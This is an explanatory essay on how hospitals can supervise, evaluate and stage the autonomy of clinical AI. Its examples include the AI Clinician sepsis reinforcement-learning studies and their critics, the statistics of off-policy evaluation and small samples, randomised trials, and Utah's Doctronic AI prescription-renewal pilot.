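One common proposal is to have the doctor write down her own choice before the computer shows its recommendation. Researchers call this kind of technique cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

In the heart-sound trial, having physicians judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that judging first helps.

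Judging first helps only if the doctor's own judgement is reliable. When she and the computer choose different drugs, she still doesn't know which of them is wrong. If she has no good evidence for her choice, she may reasonably accept the computer's. Judging first also takes up much of the time that the computer was meant to save.

If the hospital keeps both her first answer and her final one, it can also see how often the computer changes her mind. Where the right answer later becomes known, it can check whether those changes were improvements.

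### Planting errors

Neely proposes testing supervisors directly by planting known errors among the machine's recommendations and counting how many they catch. If they catch too few, the organisation should not count their review as a safeguard. On the ward, the software would have to cancel a planted dose if the doctor approved it, so that no patient received it.

The results could also help the hospital estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose it plants 20 errors among 1,000 recommendations, and doctors catch 15 of them and six real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, doctors catch 75% of them, so there were about eight real errors and two reached patients. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct recommendations, since a doctor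 who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling the doctor straight away that an error was planted might limit the loss of trust. But the test may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work. In the example, they face 28 errors instead of eight, so they have more reason to check carefully.

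The greater limitation is that people can plant only errors they recognise. A hospital can plant a tenfold overdose, another patient's blood test or a drug that the patient is allergic to. When two drugs are both plausible as a patient's third, it cannot plant the worse one, because it does not know which is worse. If doctors caught every planted error, the hospital would learn that they can stop gross mistakes, but not how well they judge the system's choice between plausible drugs.

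### Practice by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Many operators would welcome this. She knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

There is some evidence that adaptive automation can help a supervisor catch the system's errors. The National Academies cite research in which periods of manual work, which an adaptive system can schedule, helped people keep their skills. In a flight-simulator experiment, such periods also helped people detect failures.

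A doctor could usefully practise adjusting norepinephrine, because the blood pressure soon shows whether she judged the dose well. Choosing a third drug by hand would keep her used to making the decision, but it would not make her better at it if she never learned which choices were right. A simulator has the same limitation, because its designers would have to program a response to epinephrine without knowing how a real patient would respond. Bainbridge noted that nobody can teach operators about unknown properties of a system, though operators can practise solving problems with what is known.

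If the pump adjusts doses better than the doctor, patients receive slightly worse care while she practises. Practising on simulators avoids this but takes up staff time. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A hospital that counts the savings from automation should therefore subtract the cost of keeping its supervisors competent.

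### Checking fewer cases more carefully

A doctor who has to approve every recommendation may not examine any of them properly. Suppose she has 100 minutes to review 100 recommendations, five of which are wrong, and she catches 10% of errors with a one-minute look and 60% with a ten-minute review.

| How she spends the time | Wrong recommendations she examines | Errors she catches, on average |
|---|---|---|
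| One minute on each case | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ten minutes on 10 random cases | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ten minutes on 10 cases chosen as risky | 3 | 1.8 |

Careful review catches the most errors if the hospital knows which cases to check. The hospital can direct doctors to patients with missing data, unusually high doses or a faulty sensor. For the third drug, the computer may give wrong recommendations with high confidence, so its confidence is a poor guide to which cases need attention.

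Random checks catch fewer errors in this example, but they show how often errors occur across all cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians before approval, and then have experts spot-check it or audit random samples. This would save specialists a great deal of time but leave most patients without a reviewer, so it suits systems already known to perform well. Like the doctor at the bedside, an expert who audits the choice of a third drug cannot tell which drug was right.

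According to Neely, the researchers who ran the heart-sound trial favour monitoring by the whole organisation because thousands of decisions can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see. Some of these patterns are visible even when nobody knows the right answer. If a computer recommended epinephrine for 30% of eligible patients last month and 60% this month, the hospital should find out whether its patients or its software changed. But this kind of monitoring detects only changes, so it would miss a computer that had favoured the worse drug since it was installed.

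## How missing knowledge about outcomes can be gained

Finding out whether a computer has been choosing the worse of two drugs requires comparing patients who received one drug with similar patients who received the other. Supporters of supervision and supporters of autonomy disagree about which arrangement makes this easier. Doctors who make up their own minds often treat similar patients differently, which provides comparisons, but they rarely write down all their reasons. A computer that decides alone can keep a full log of its decisions, but it may give all similar patients the same drug, so there would be no similar patients on the other drug to compare them with.

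### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

When doctors give more of a drug to sicker patients, a helpful drug can look harmful, as epinephrine did in the example of patients with mottled skin. Researchers call this confounding, which occurs when something that affects both the treatment and the outcome distorts the treatment's apparent effect. A hospital can correct for this confounding if it has recorded how ill each patient was. The table below uses invented data for 1,600 patients who received either a high or a low dose of a drug.

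| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 300 of 600 died (50%) | 120 of 200 died (60%) |
| Less ill | 20 of 200 died (10%) | 120 of 600 died (20%) |
| All patients | 320 of 800 died (40%) | 240 of 800 died (30%) |

Overall, the high dose seems to raise the death rate by 10 percentage points, although it lowers the rate by 10 points within each group.

Half of the patients were severely ill, so the hospital corrects the figures by weighting the two groups equally in each column. The corrected death rates are 30% for the high dose and 40% for the low dose, the reverse of the raw figures.

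But errors in the record make this correction less accurate. Suppose the record puts a quarter of the patients in each cell of the table into the wrong severity group. Among patients recorded as severely ill, 46% would then have died after the high dose and 40% after the low dose, compared with 30% and 24% among the rest. Even after the hospital adjusts for severity, the death rate still looks 6 percentage points higher with the high dose. Adding more patients with the same faulty records would not change that.

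*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistical test can show that a record contains every confounder. Researchers have to ask clinicians what influenced their decisions and check whether those factors were recorded.

### What the AI Clinician learned

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to use such records to find better treatment for sepsis. The researchers trained a program, the AI Clinician, on data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which sequence of actions earns the greatest reward.

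The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states, based on 48 measurements and other facts about the patient. Its 25 possible actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, the class of drugs that includes norepinephrine. The program estimated from the records how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another. It received a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty of 100 if the patient died. The program calculated which action had the best expected result in each state. The researchers left out rare actions, so the program could recommend only what doctors had done fairly often.

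The result was a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The researchers tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI's policy at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100. If the estimate for the AI's policy is right, at most about 8% of these patients would have died in hospital under it, compared with the 16.4% who did. Patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI's recommendations also had the lowest death rate.

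But no doctor had followed the AI's advice, so the researchers had to estimate its value from what happened to patients whom doctors had treated without it.

### Judging one policy by the records of another

The usual method, called importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the new policy. Let π₀(*a* | *s*) be the probability that doctors choose action *a* for a patient in state *s*, and π₁(*a* | *s*) the probability under the new policy. Each patient's weight is the product, over all the decisions *t* in their treatment, of the ratio between the two:

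*w* = ∏ₜ π₁(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π₀(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

If *R* is each patient's reward and *n* is the number of patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *w·R*.

Suppose doctors gave vasopressin to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone. Each of those 200 patients gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and so stands for five patients. The other 800 get a weight of zero, because their outcomes without vasopressin don't show what it would have done for them.

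For a single decision, 200 useful records may be enough. But sepsis treatment involves a series of decisions, and a record keeps its full value only if the doctor agreed with the new policy on every one. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would, on average, still match a policy that always recommends one action per state.

| Chance that the doctor agrees at each decision | After 1 decision | After 5 | After 13 |
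|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 2,542 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 550 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 1 |

In the last case, the one matching patient would have a weight of 8,192, and the evaluation of the policy would depend on whether that patient lived.

Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

which equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same and shrinks as a few patients come to dominate. In the vasopressin example it is 200.

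Records from many patients can provide little information about a new policy if few of those patients received the treatment it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues, whose team included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a policy similar to the AI Clinician's on records from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received the treatment it recommended throughout. Those patients were an unusual group, staying in intensive care for about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched just 167 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports the same problem with drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, where 44,894 patients provided about as much information as 94.

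The same arithmetic applies to newer models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) also evaluates its policies from past records. All 500 patients in its test count fully only when the new policy is identical to the researchers' estimate of what doctors did, so past records are most informative about a policy that would leave treatment unchanged.

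### The AI Clinician's critics

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues asked why a policy of giving no drugs had scored better than the doctors in most of the original paper's tests, and they thought the scoring method was at fault. If the AI recommends something different from what doctors did for a very sick patient, that patient's record gets almost no weight in the score, so the AI is rarely graded on the hardest cases.

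They also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary may then show a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to people who do not need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

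In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses to patients. They said that Jeter's version used different data and a different model, and that a single patient proved little. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well only because the method had evaluated it on the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

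The reply resolves the concern about the single patient but not the scoring problem. The AI evidently did not score better by withholding drugs, but the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice could still have been unusual in some other way, as they were in the 2018 experiment by Gottesman and colleagues.

That experiment also undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the lowest rates where the gap was smallest. They got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most recommended doses were small, and the patients who received much larger ones were the sickest.

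The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times from different random starting points, the later recommendations agreed with the first set only 26% of the time. Komorowski's team guarded against lucky results by testing its policy on records from other hospitals. That check is sensible, but if doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients, both sets of records will contain the same confounding.

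*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) later addressed several of these criticisms. Its program advised on only one decision, whether to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. It used one-hour blocks and was rewarded for improvements in blood pressure and other measures as well as survival. In records from 227 hospitals, doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the program would have recommended it for 87%. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the program advised.

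Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for effects that could not be real, such as an effect on whether patients died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered block. This check can expose a faulty analysis, but it cannot reveal everything the doctors knew. For example, the program did not use the source of the infection, which may affect both the treatment and the chance of survival. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had not shown a significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. Those trials did not test this rule, so it could still be right, but it needs its own trial.

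*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that past records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. A rarely used drug such as methylene blue may have too little existing practice to refine.

### Running silently beside doctors

In a silent trial, the computer makes recommendations about current patients, but their doctors do not act on its advice. This puts nobody at risk and can reveal a broken data feed, an absurd dose or a large difference between today's patients and those in the training records.

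The AI Clinician's developers first ran the system on batches of data from British patients and showed the results to off-duty doctors, according to Imperial College London's trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*. The next study would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. The registration lists that study as not yet enrolling and a large randomised trial as a later step, so the claim that the AI Clinician would save lives is still based on past records.

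A silent trial cannot test that claim. Suppose the computer agrees with the doctors in 700 of 1,000 decisions and disagrees in 300. Following the computer would have changed the decision only in those 300 cases, and in each of them the hospital sees only the result of the doctor's choice, so it cannot tell whether the computer's choice would have been better.

The hospital can instead ask doctors what they think of the advice. According to the trial directory MedPath, doctors in the bedside study will say whether a suggested dose seems too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. Their answers can expose gross errors but are much less useful for judging new advice.

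*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes this difficulty in a simulated intensive-care unit. Its researchers wrote unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked them. But a system that improves on current practice will also recommend things most clinicians would not do, and there is no agreed right answer for sepsis that would distinguish these improvements from unsafe recommendations.

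### Recording why doctors override

If doctors can override the recommendations, the hospital can compare some outcomes, because one doctor may follow advice that another rejects for a similar patient. The comparison is fair only if the hospital knows how the patients differed. Asking doctors for their reasons can help identify those differences.

In an example from *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), the electronic record omits some of a patient's fluid losses, so the AI Clinician could recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. If she records this when she overrides the advice, the developers learn that they left out something important.

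Analysts still cannot correct for a factor that doctors record only when they override the computer's advice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have excess fluid in their bodies, and doctors mention it only in the 80 cases where they reject the advice. In the record, the other 120 look the same as patients who never had excess fluid. The hospital can learn from overrides what to measure, but it then has to measure it in every patient.

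A doctor's stated reasons can also be incomplete or wrong. She may act on an impression she cannot put into words, or give the reason that sounds most respectable. It would also be useful to ask her which other treatments she would have accepted, because the hospital could reasonably choose at random among the treatments she finds acceptable.

### Letting chance choose between acceptable options

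In a randomised trial, researchers assign each patient a treatment at random. With enough patients, the groups will be similar in every respect, including how their skin looked and anything else nobody recorded, so researchers do not need to know what the confounders are.

Randomising treatments is compatible with close supervision. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 patients at 51 hospital sites to receive either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid first. Doctors could exclude a patient if they thought the trial was unsuitable for them. They also chose the blood-pressure target and the type of vasopressor, and could give extra fluid to patients in the first group who needed it.

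Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors, at 0.6% compared with 5.0%.

The AI Clinician had also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. If that shift alone could halve deaths, a trial of this size should have shown a clear difference, so the AI Clinician's large estimated benefit is now harder to believe. It might still help by choosing the right patients for each approach, which Peake and colleagues did not test.

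The effect of a veto on such a trial depends on when the doctor uses it. If she excludes a patient before patients are randomly assigned to treatments, the comparison remains fair, though the result may not apply to patients like the one she excluded. If she changes a patient's treatment afterwards, the treatments the two groups receive become more alike. For example, if a drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30%, but doctors switch a representative 20% of each group to the other treatment, the difference in death rates shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the researchers need nearly three times as many patients to detect it.

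Researchers compare all patients by the treatment they were randomly assigned, as Peake and colleagues did, rather than by the treatment they actually received. If doctors mostly withheld the drug from the sickest patients, the drug would look beneficial in a comparison by treatment received even if it had no effect.

A hospital can also randomise whether doctors see the computer's advice, as the Dane County bail trial did with judges. Because doctors can still veto the advice, the result would show whether advice and supervision together improve survival, but not whether the computer would do better alone.

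### Treatments that change as the patient does

In a sequential randomised trial, researchers randomise patients again at later stages. This lets them learn how the best second treatment depends on the first, which they could not learn by randomising only once. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to start vasopressin early or late. Six hours later, 40% of each group are still in shock, and the researchers randomly assign these patients to either epinephrine or methylene blue.

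The trial then contains four policies. One of them is to start vasopressin early and add epinephrine if the patient is still in shock. Of the 500 patients who started early, 300 recovered without a further drug and 100 received epinephrine, so 400 patients followed this policy. Under the weights described above, each of the 300 counts twice because they had a one-in-two chance of receiving their treatment, and each of the 100 counts four times because they had a one-in-four chance. The effective sample size is about 357, far larger than the 25 patients in the Boston data.

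The researchers also know the exact probability of giving each drug, because they set it. With past records, they have to estimate how likely a doctor was to give each drug, and the estimate is wrong if the doctor acted on something unrecorded. A veto at the second stage brings back some of that uncertainty, unless doctors rule out options before the random draw and record which ones they ruled out.

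Sequential trials quickly become impractical as the number of stages grows. Thirteen decisions with two options each produce 8,192 possible treatment sequences. Researchers can instead write down one complete policy and compare it with usual care.

*Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* reports a trial of this kind in 86 centres in 19 countries. Capillary refill time is how long colour takes to return to a fingertip after someone presses it, and a slow return is a sign of poor circulation. In one group, doctors followed a protocol for adjusting each patient's fluids and drugs based on refill time, blood pressure and ultrasound of the heart. Baranwal (2026) reports in *Capillary Refill-Guided Resuscitation Improves Outcomes in Early Septic Shock* that these patients had better outcomes than those who received usual care.

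The trial can justify using the protocol even if nobody knows why it works. The benefit might come from the fluids, the drugs or simply more frequent visits to the bedside. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, so the difference in outcomes is good evidence that the protocol as a whole works. A trial could likewise justify using a computer whose reasoning no doctor could follow. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, tested a new way of working as a whole without separating the effects of its parts.

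Such a trial measures the average result, so a policy that helps most patients could still harm some. Its result applies only to the version the researchers tested. In the sepsis trial, the measured outcome combined deaths with time on life support and in hospital, so a better result does not necessarily mean that fewer people died.

A program that keeps learning also needs to be compared with the same treatment given without adaptation, because any benefit might come from the treatment itself. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a trial in which a learning program chose the type and timing of tips for one group, a second group received tips at random, and a third received only messages asking about their mood. Depression scores fell by an average of 25% across all the groups, and the learning program had no overall advantage, so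 without the other two groups, researchers might have credited the improvement to the program.

### Does supervision help or hinder learning?

Supporters of autonomy can argue that doctors' vetoes are a large part of the problem. A computer that decides alone acts only on stored data, not on unrecorded impressions. If it gives epinephrine whenever a blood test exceeds some threshold, researchers can compare patients just above the threshold with otherwise very similar patients just below it. Doctors' exceptions near the threshold would make that comparison less reliable.

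But consistency helps only where similar patients get different treatments. Far from the threshold, every patient with the same record gets the same treatment, so the hospital learns nothing about the alternative. If every hospital uses the same mistaken policy, after a few years there may be no recent patients who were treated differently and whose outcomes could reveal the mistake.

Researchers can learn about outcomes from cases where doctors disagree about treatment. If some intensive-care specialists use methylene blue and others never do, and patients get whichever doctor is on duty, researchers can compare the two groups of patients somewhat as they would in a randomised trial. The comparison is imperfect because doctors who favour methylene blue may also differ in how much fluid they give or how closely they watch their patients.

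The best way to learn about outcomes is to vary recommendations deliberately and record how they were varied. Neither supervised adaptive automation nor full autonomy does this by itself, but a computer can easily do it under either arrangement. Under supervision, a doctor could rule out any drug she thinks unsafe for a patient, and the computer could then pick at random among the rest and record the probabilities it used. The hospital could compare drugs only in patients for whom she left more than one option, but her vetoes would not bias that comparison.

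The number of patients that trials need is a strong reason to build them into ordinary care. A trial needs about 700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 30%, and about 19,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 38%. Peake and colleagues took four years to recruit 1,000 patients, so at that pace the larger trial would take more than 70 years. Trials run through software in hundreds of hospitals could recruit much faster, provided that patients or their families agree and someone is responsible for stopping the trial if one treatment proves worse.

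## Moving from supervision to autonomy in stages, and who is responsible

A hospital can start by having a doctor approve every recommendation, collect results, and let the computer act alone on certain kinds of case once the results are good enough. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving AI this kind of limited independence. The hospital then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and who is responsible for the harm when the computer gets an unchecked case wrong.

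### Where case-by-case approval ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. The table applies them to septic shock.

| Level | What the system does | Possible example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Shows how blood pressure has changed since morning |
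| A1 | Gives advice | Recommends epinephrine |
| A2 | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person confirms | Programs the pump, which starts when the doctor approves |
| A3 | Acts alone within set limits | Adjusts norepinephrine between a minimum and a maximum dose |
| A4 | Manages care by itself and adapts as it goes | Chooses and changes all the patient's drugs |

Case-by-case approval ends at what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. At A2, a person who understands the action has to authorise it for this particular patient, which is no longer required at A3. The doctor still has some authority at A3 because she decides in advance which patients the pump may treat and how far it may change the dose. A pump that gave her one minute to object before it acted would presumably belong at A3, because failing to object does not amount to authorising the dose.

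A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so the same system could be at A3 for adjusting norepinephrine and at A1 for choosing a third drug. Liu and Liu suggest that hospitals keep two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the place where the system will work, and lists the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital can withhold an action, move it down a level or suspend it. Hospitals don't have to increase autonomy, and some tasks may stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

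*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital could write such a scope of practice. Staff divide the work into small tasks and rate each one by its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's understanding of the context. High-stakes tasks whose output is hard to verify, such as choosing a third drug, stay with the physician.

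For AI that controls physical equipment, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* that a system's authority should depend not only on its competence but also on whether people can recover from its failures. They ask whether someone can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and whether the harm has an upper bound. Small changes to the norepinephrine dose do well on all of these criteria if the pump has a maximum dose. A wrong choice of third drug fails the first criterion, because nobody can tell that the choice was wrong.

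This rule is cautious, but if the computer chose better than doctors, the rule would still keep it under supervision, and some patients who might have lived would die. Both frameworks are also proposals that need testing, as Liu and Liu acknowledge.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying a staged handover with real patients. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for a $4 fee through an AI system from the company Doctronic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the plan.

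The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. About 190 drugs are eligible, including statins, blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth-control pills. The list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The contract excludes controlled substances, and the company left out all injectable drugs as a precaution, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

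A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI then asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy.

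The AI passes the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, the patient may be having complications from the drug, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI.

Under the contract, physician review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
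|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts use different units. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that phase one would end only after 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or at least 2,250 in total. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) counts requests within each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, which may explain some of the differences. These differences greatly affect what conclusions the pilot can support.

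The state published the first five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought that 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% too cautious. Out of 1,000 cases, that would come to:

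| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case on | 193 | 87 |

Doctronic prefers a figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. But the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians.

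### The medical board's objection

In April, before these results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its 11 members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill needs a fresh review of the patient's dose, side effects and other drugs, and that without one a patient can stay on a poor treatment for years.

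KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused to halt the pilot. Officials said that it already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

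The reply addresses the fear of an unsupervised machine, since the AI was still supervised. It addresses the complaint about reassessment less well, because Doctronic's reviewers judged the information the AI had gathered and did not examine the patient. But the board's standard may be higher than ordinary practice. Doctronic's proposal says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and the fair comparison is with what doctors do now.

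In later data, covering January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of patients' 2,317 requests, according to an investigation by local journalists cited in Nonalgorithmic. That share is much smaller than 72%, probably because many requests end before the AI reaches a recommendation. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. The company reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

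In October 2026, Utah went further and approved three more pilots. In one, an AI from Nolla Health may write a patient's first prescription for acne, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, a physician reviews every case. But the three pilots could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

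Moving from renewals to first prescriptions is a substantial step, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of drug, while a renewal continues a decision a clinician has already made. Acne is a sensible place to try first prescriptions, because the patient can see within weeks or months whether the treatment works and can usually stop it if it doesn't.

The Doctronic pilot was still running at the start of December 2026. Its original 12 months ended in October, and the contract allows one extension of up to a year. It had not reached autonomy. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. The best-known American test of autonomous prescribing has therefore so far produced evidence only about supervised prescribing.

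### How much 250 cases can show

Suppose that physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors this allows per 100,000 renewals |
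|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 240 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | About 130 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

A phase one with no serious errors would rule out a terrible system but not a bad one. If the AI made a serious error in one case out of 200, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing none in phase one's 250 cases. A clean record through the end of phase two, 1,250 cases in total, would be five times as informative.

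Whether this is good enough depends partly on how often physicians make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. If they did so in 1% of cases, 250 cases without a serious error would not be enough to show that the AI was any better. The company would need about 600 such cases to show that the AI made fewer than half as many serious errors as physicians, which is closer to the better-than-human condition that some researchers demand.

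The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but requests from the same patient may not be. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all her renewals wrong. Suppose 250 patients make five requests each, and the correlation between errors in the same patient is 0.5. The 1,250 requests then provide only as much information as about 417 independent ones, and the highest plausible error rate is 0.72%, three times the rate calculated from the raw count.

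Mistakes can also cluster by drug. If the first 250 patients each renewed one drug, and the renewals were spread evenly over the list, each drug would come up about once. But most patients would probably renew common drugs, so the sample might contain many statins and no flecainide. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each class is better because it limits the plausible error rate to 1.2% in every class, but it still wouldn't protect patients on a rare and risky drug within a large class.

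The reviewers also have to notice the errors, which people often fail to do. If they catch only half of the serious ones, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a rate of 2.4%. The software has to stay the same too. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, because physicians often found it too cautious. That may well help patients, but the old version's cases would be weaker evidence about the new one. A strict regulator would restart the count after any change that makes the system more likely to act.

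### Why agreement is not an outcome

Utah's phase-one benchmarks measure the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but not what happens to the patient.

The physicians and the AI can be wrong together, especially when both see the same incomplete information, so their agreement is a weaker substitute than it would be if the physicians were nearly always right. Researchers point out in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, that nothing in the public documents shows that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients taking some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need regular blood tests. The AI asks patients about their tests, but a patient may not remember the result or know that she has missed a test.

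In a hypothetical example, an AI recommends renewing levothyroxine for 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have an abnormal blood test that is missing from the information the AI gathered. A physician who reads the same information approves 970 of the renewals, including those 40. The physician and the AI agree in 97% of cases, but the review has caught none of the patients who needed a different dose. The 30 renewals the physician did not approve might all have been safe.

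For renewals, the state could use better measures, such as how often patients run out of medicine, how well their blood pressure is controlled, and how many go to hospital with side effects. Ideally it would assign patients at random to the AI or the usual process, because people who choose to use a chatbot may be healthier or more organised than others. After about three months, the Utah office said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

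Checking for gross errors first is reasonable, but it means the decision to stop reviewing renewals before patients get them depends mainly on agreement. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and physician at the University of Utah, told KUER that the pilot might harm patients and yield poor data, and that the state should suspend and redesign it.

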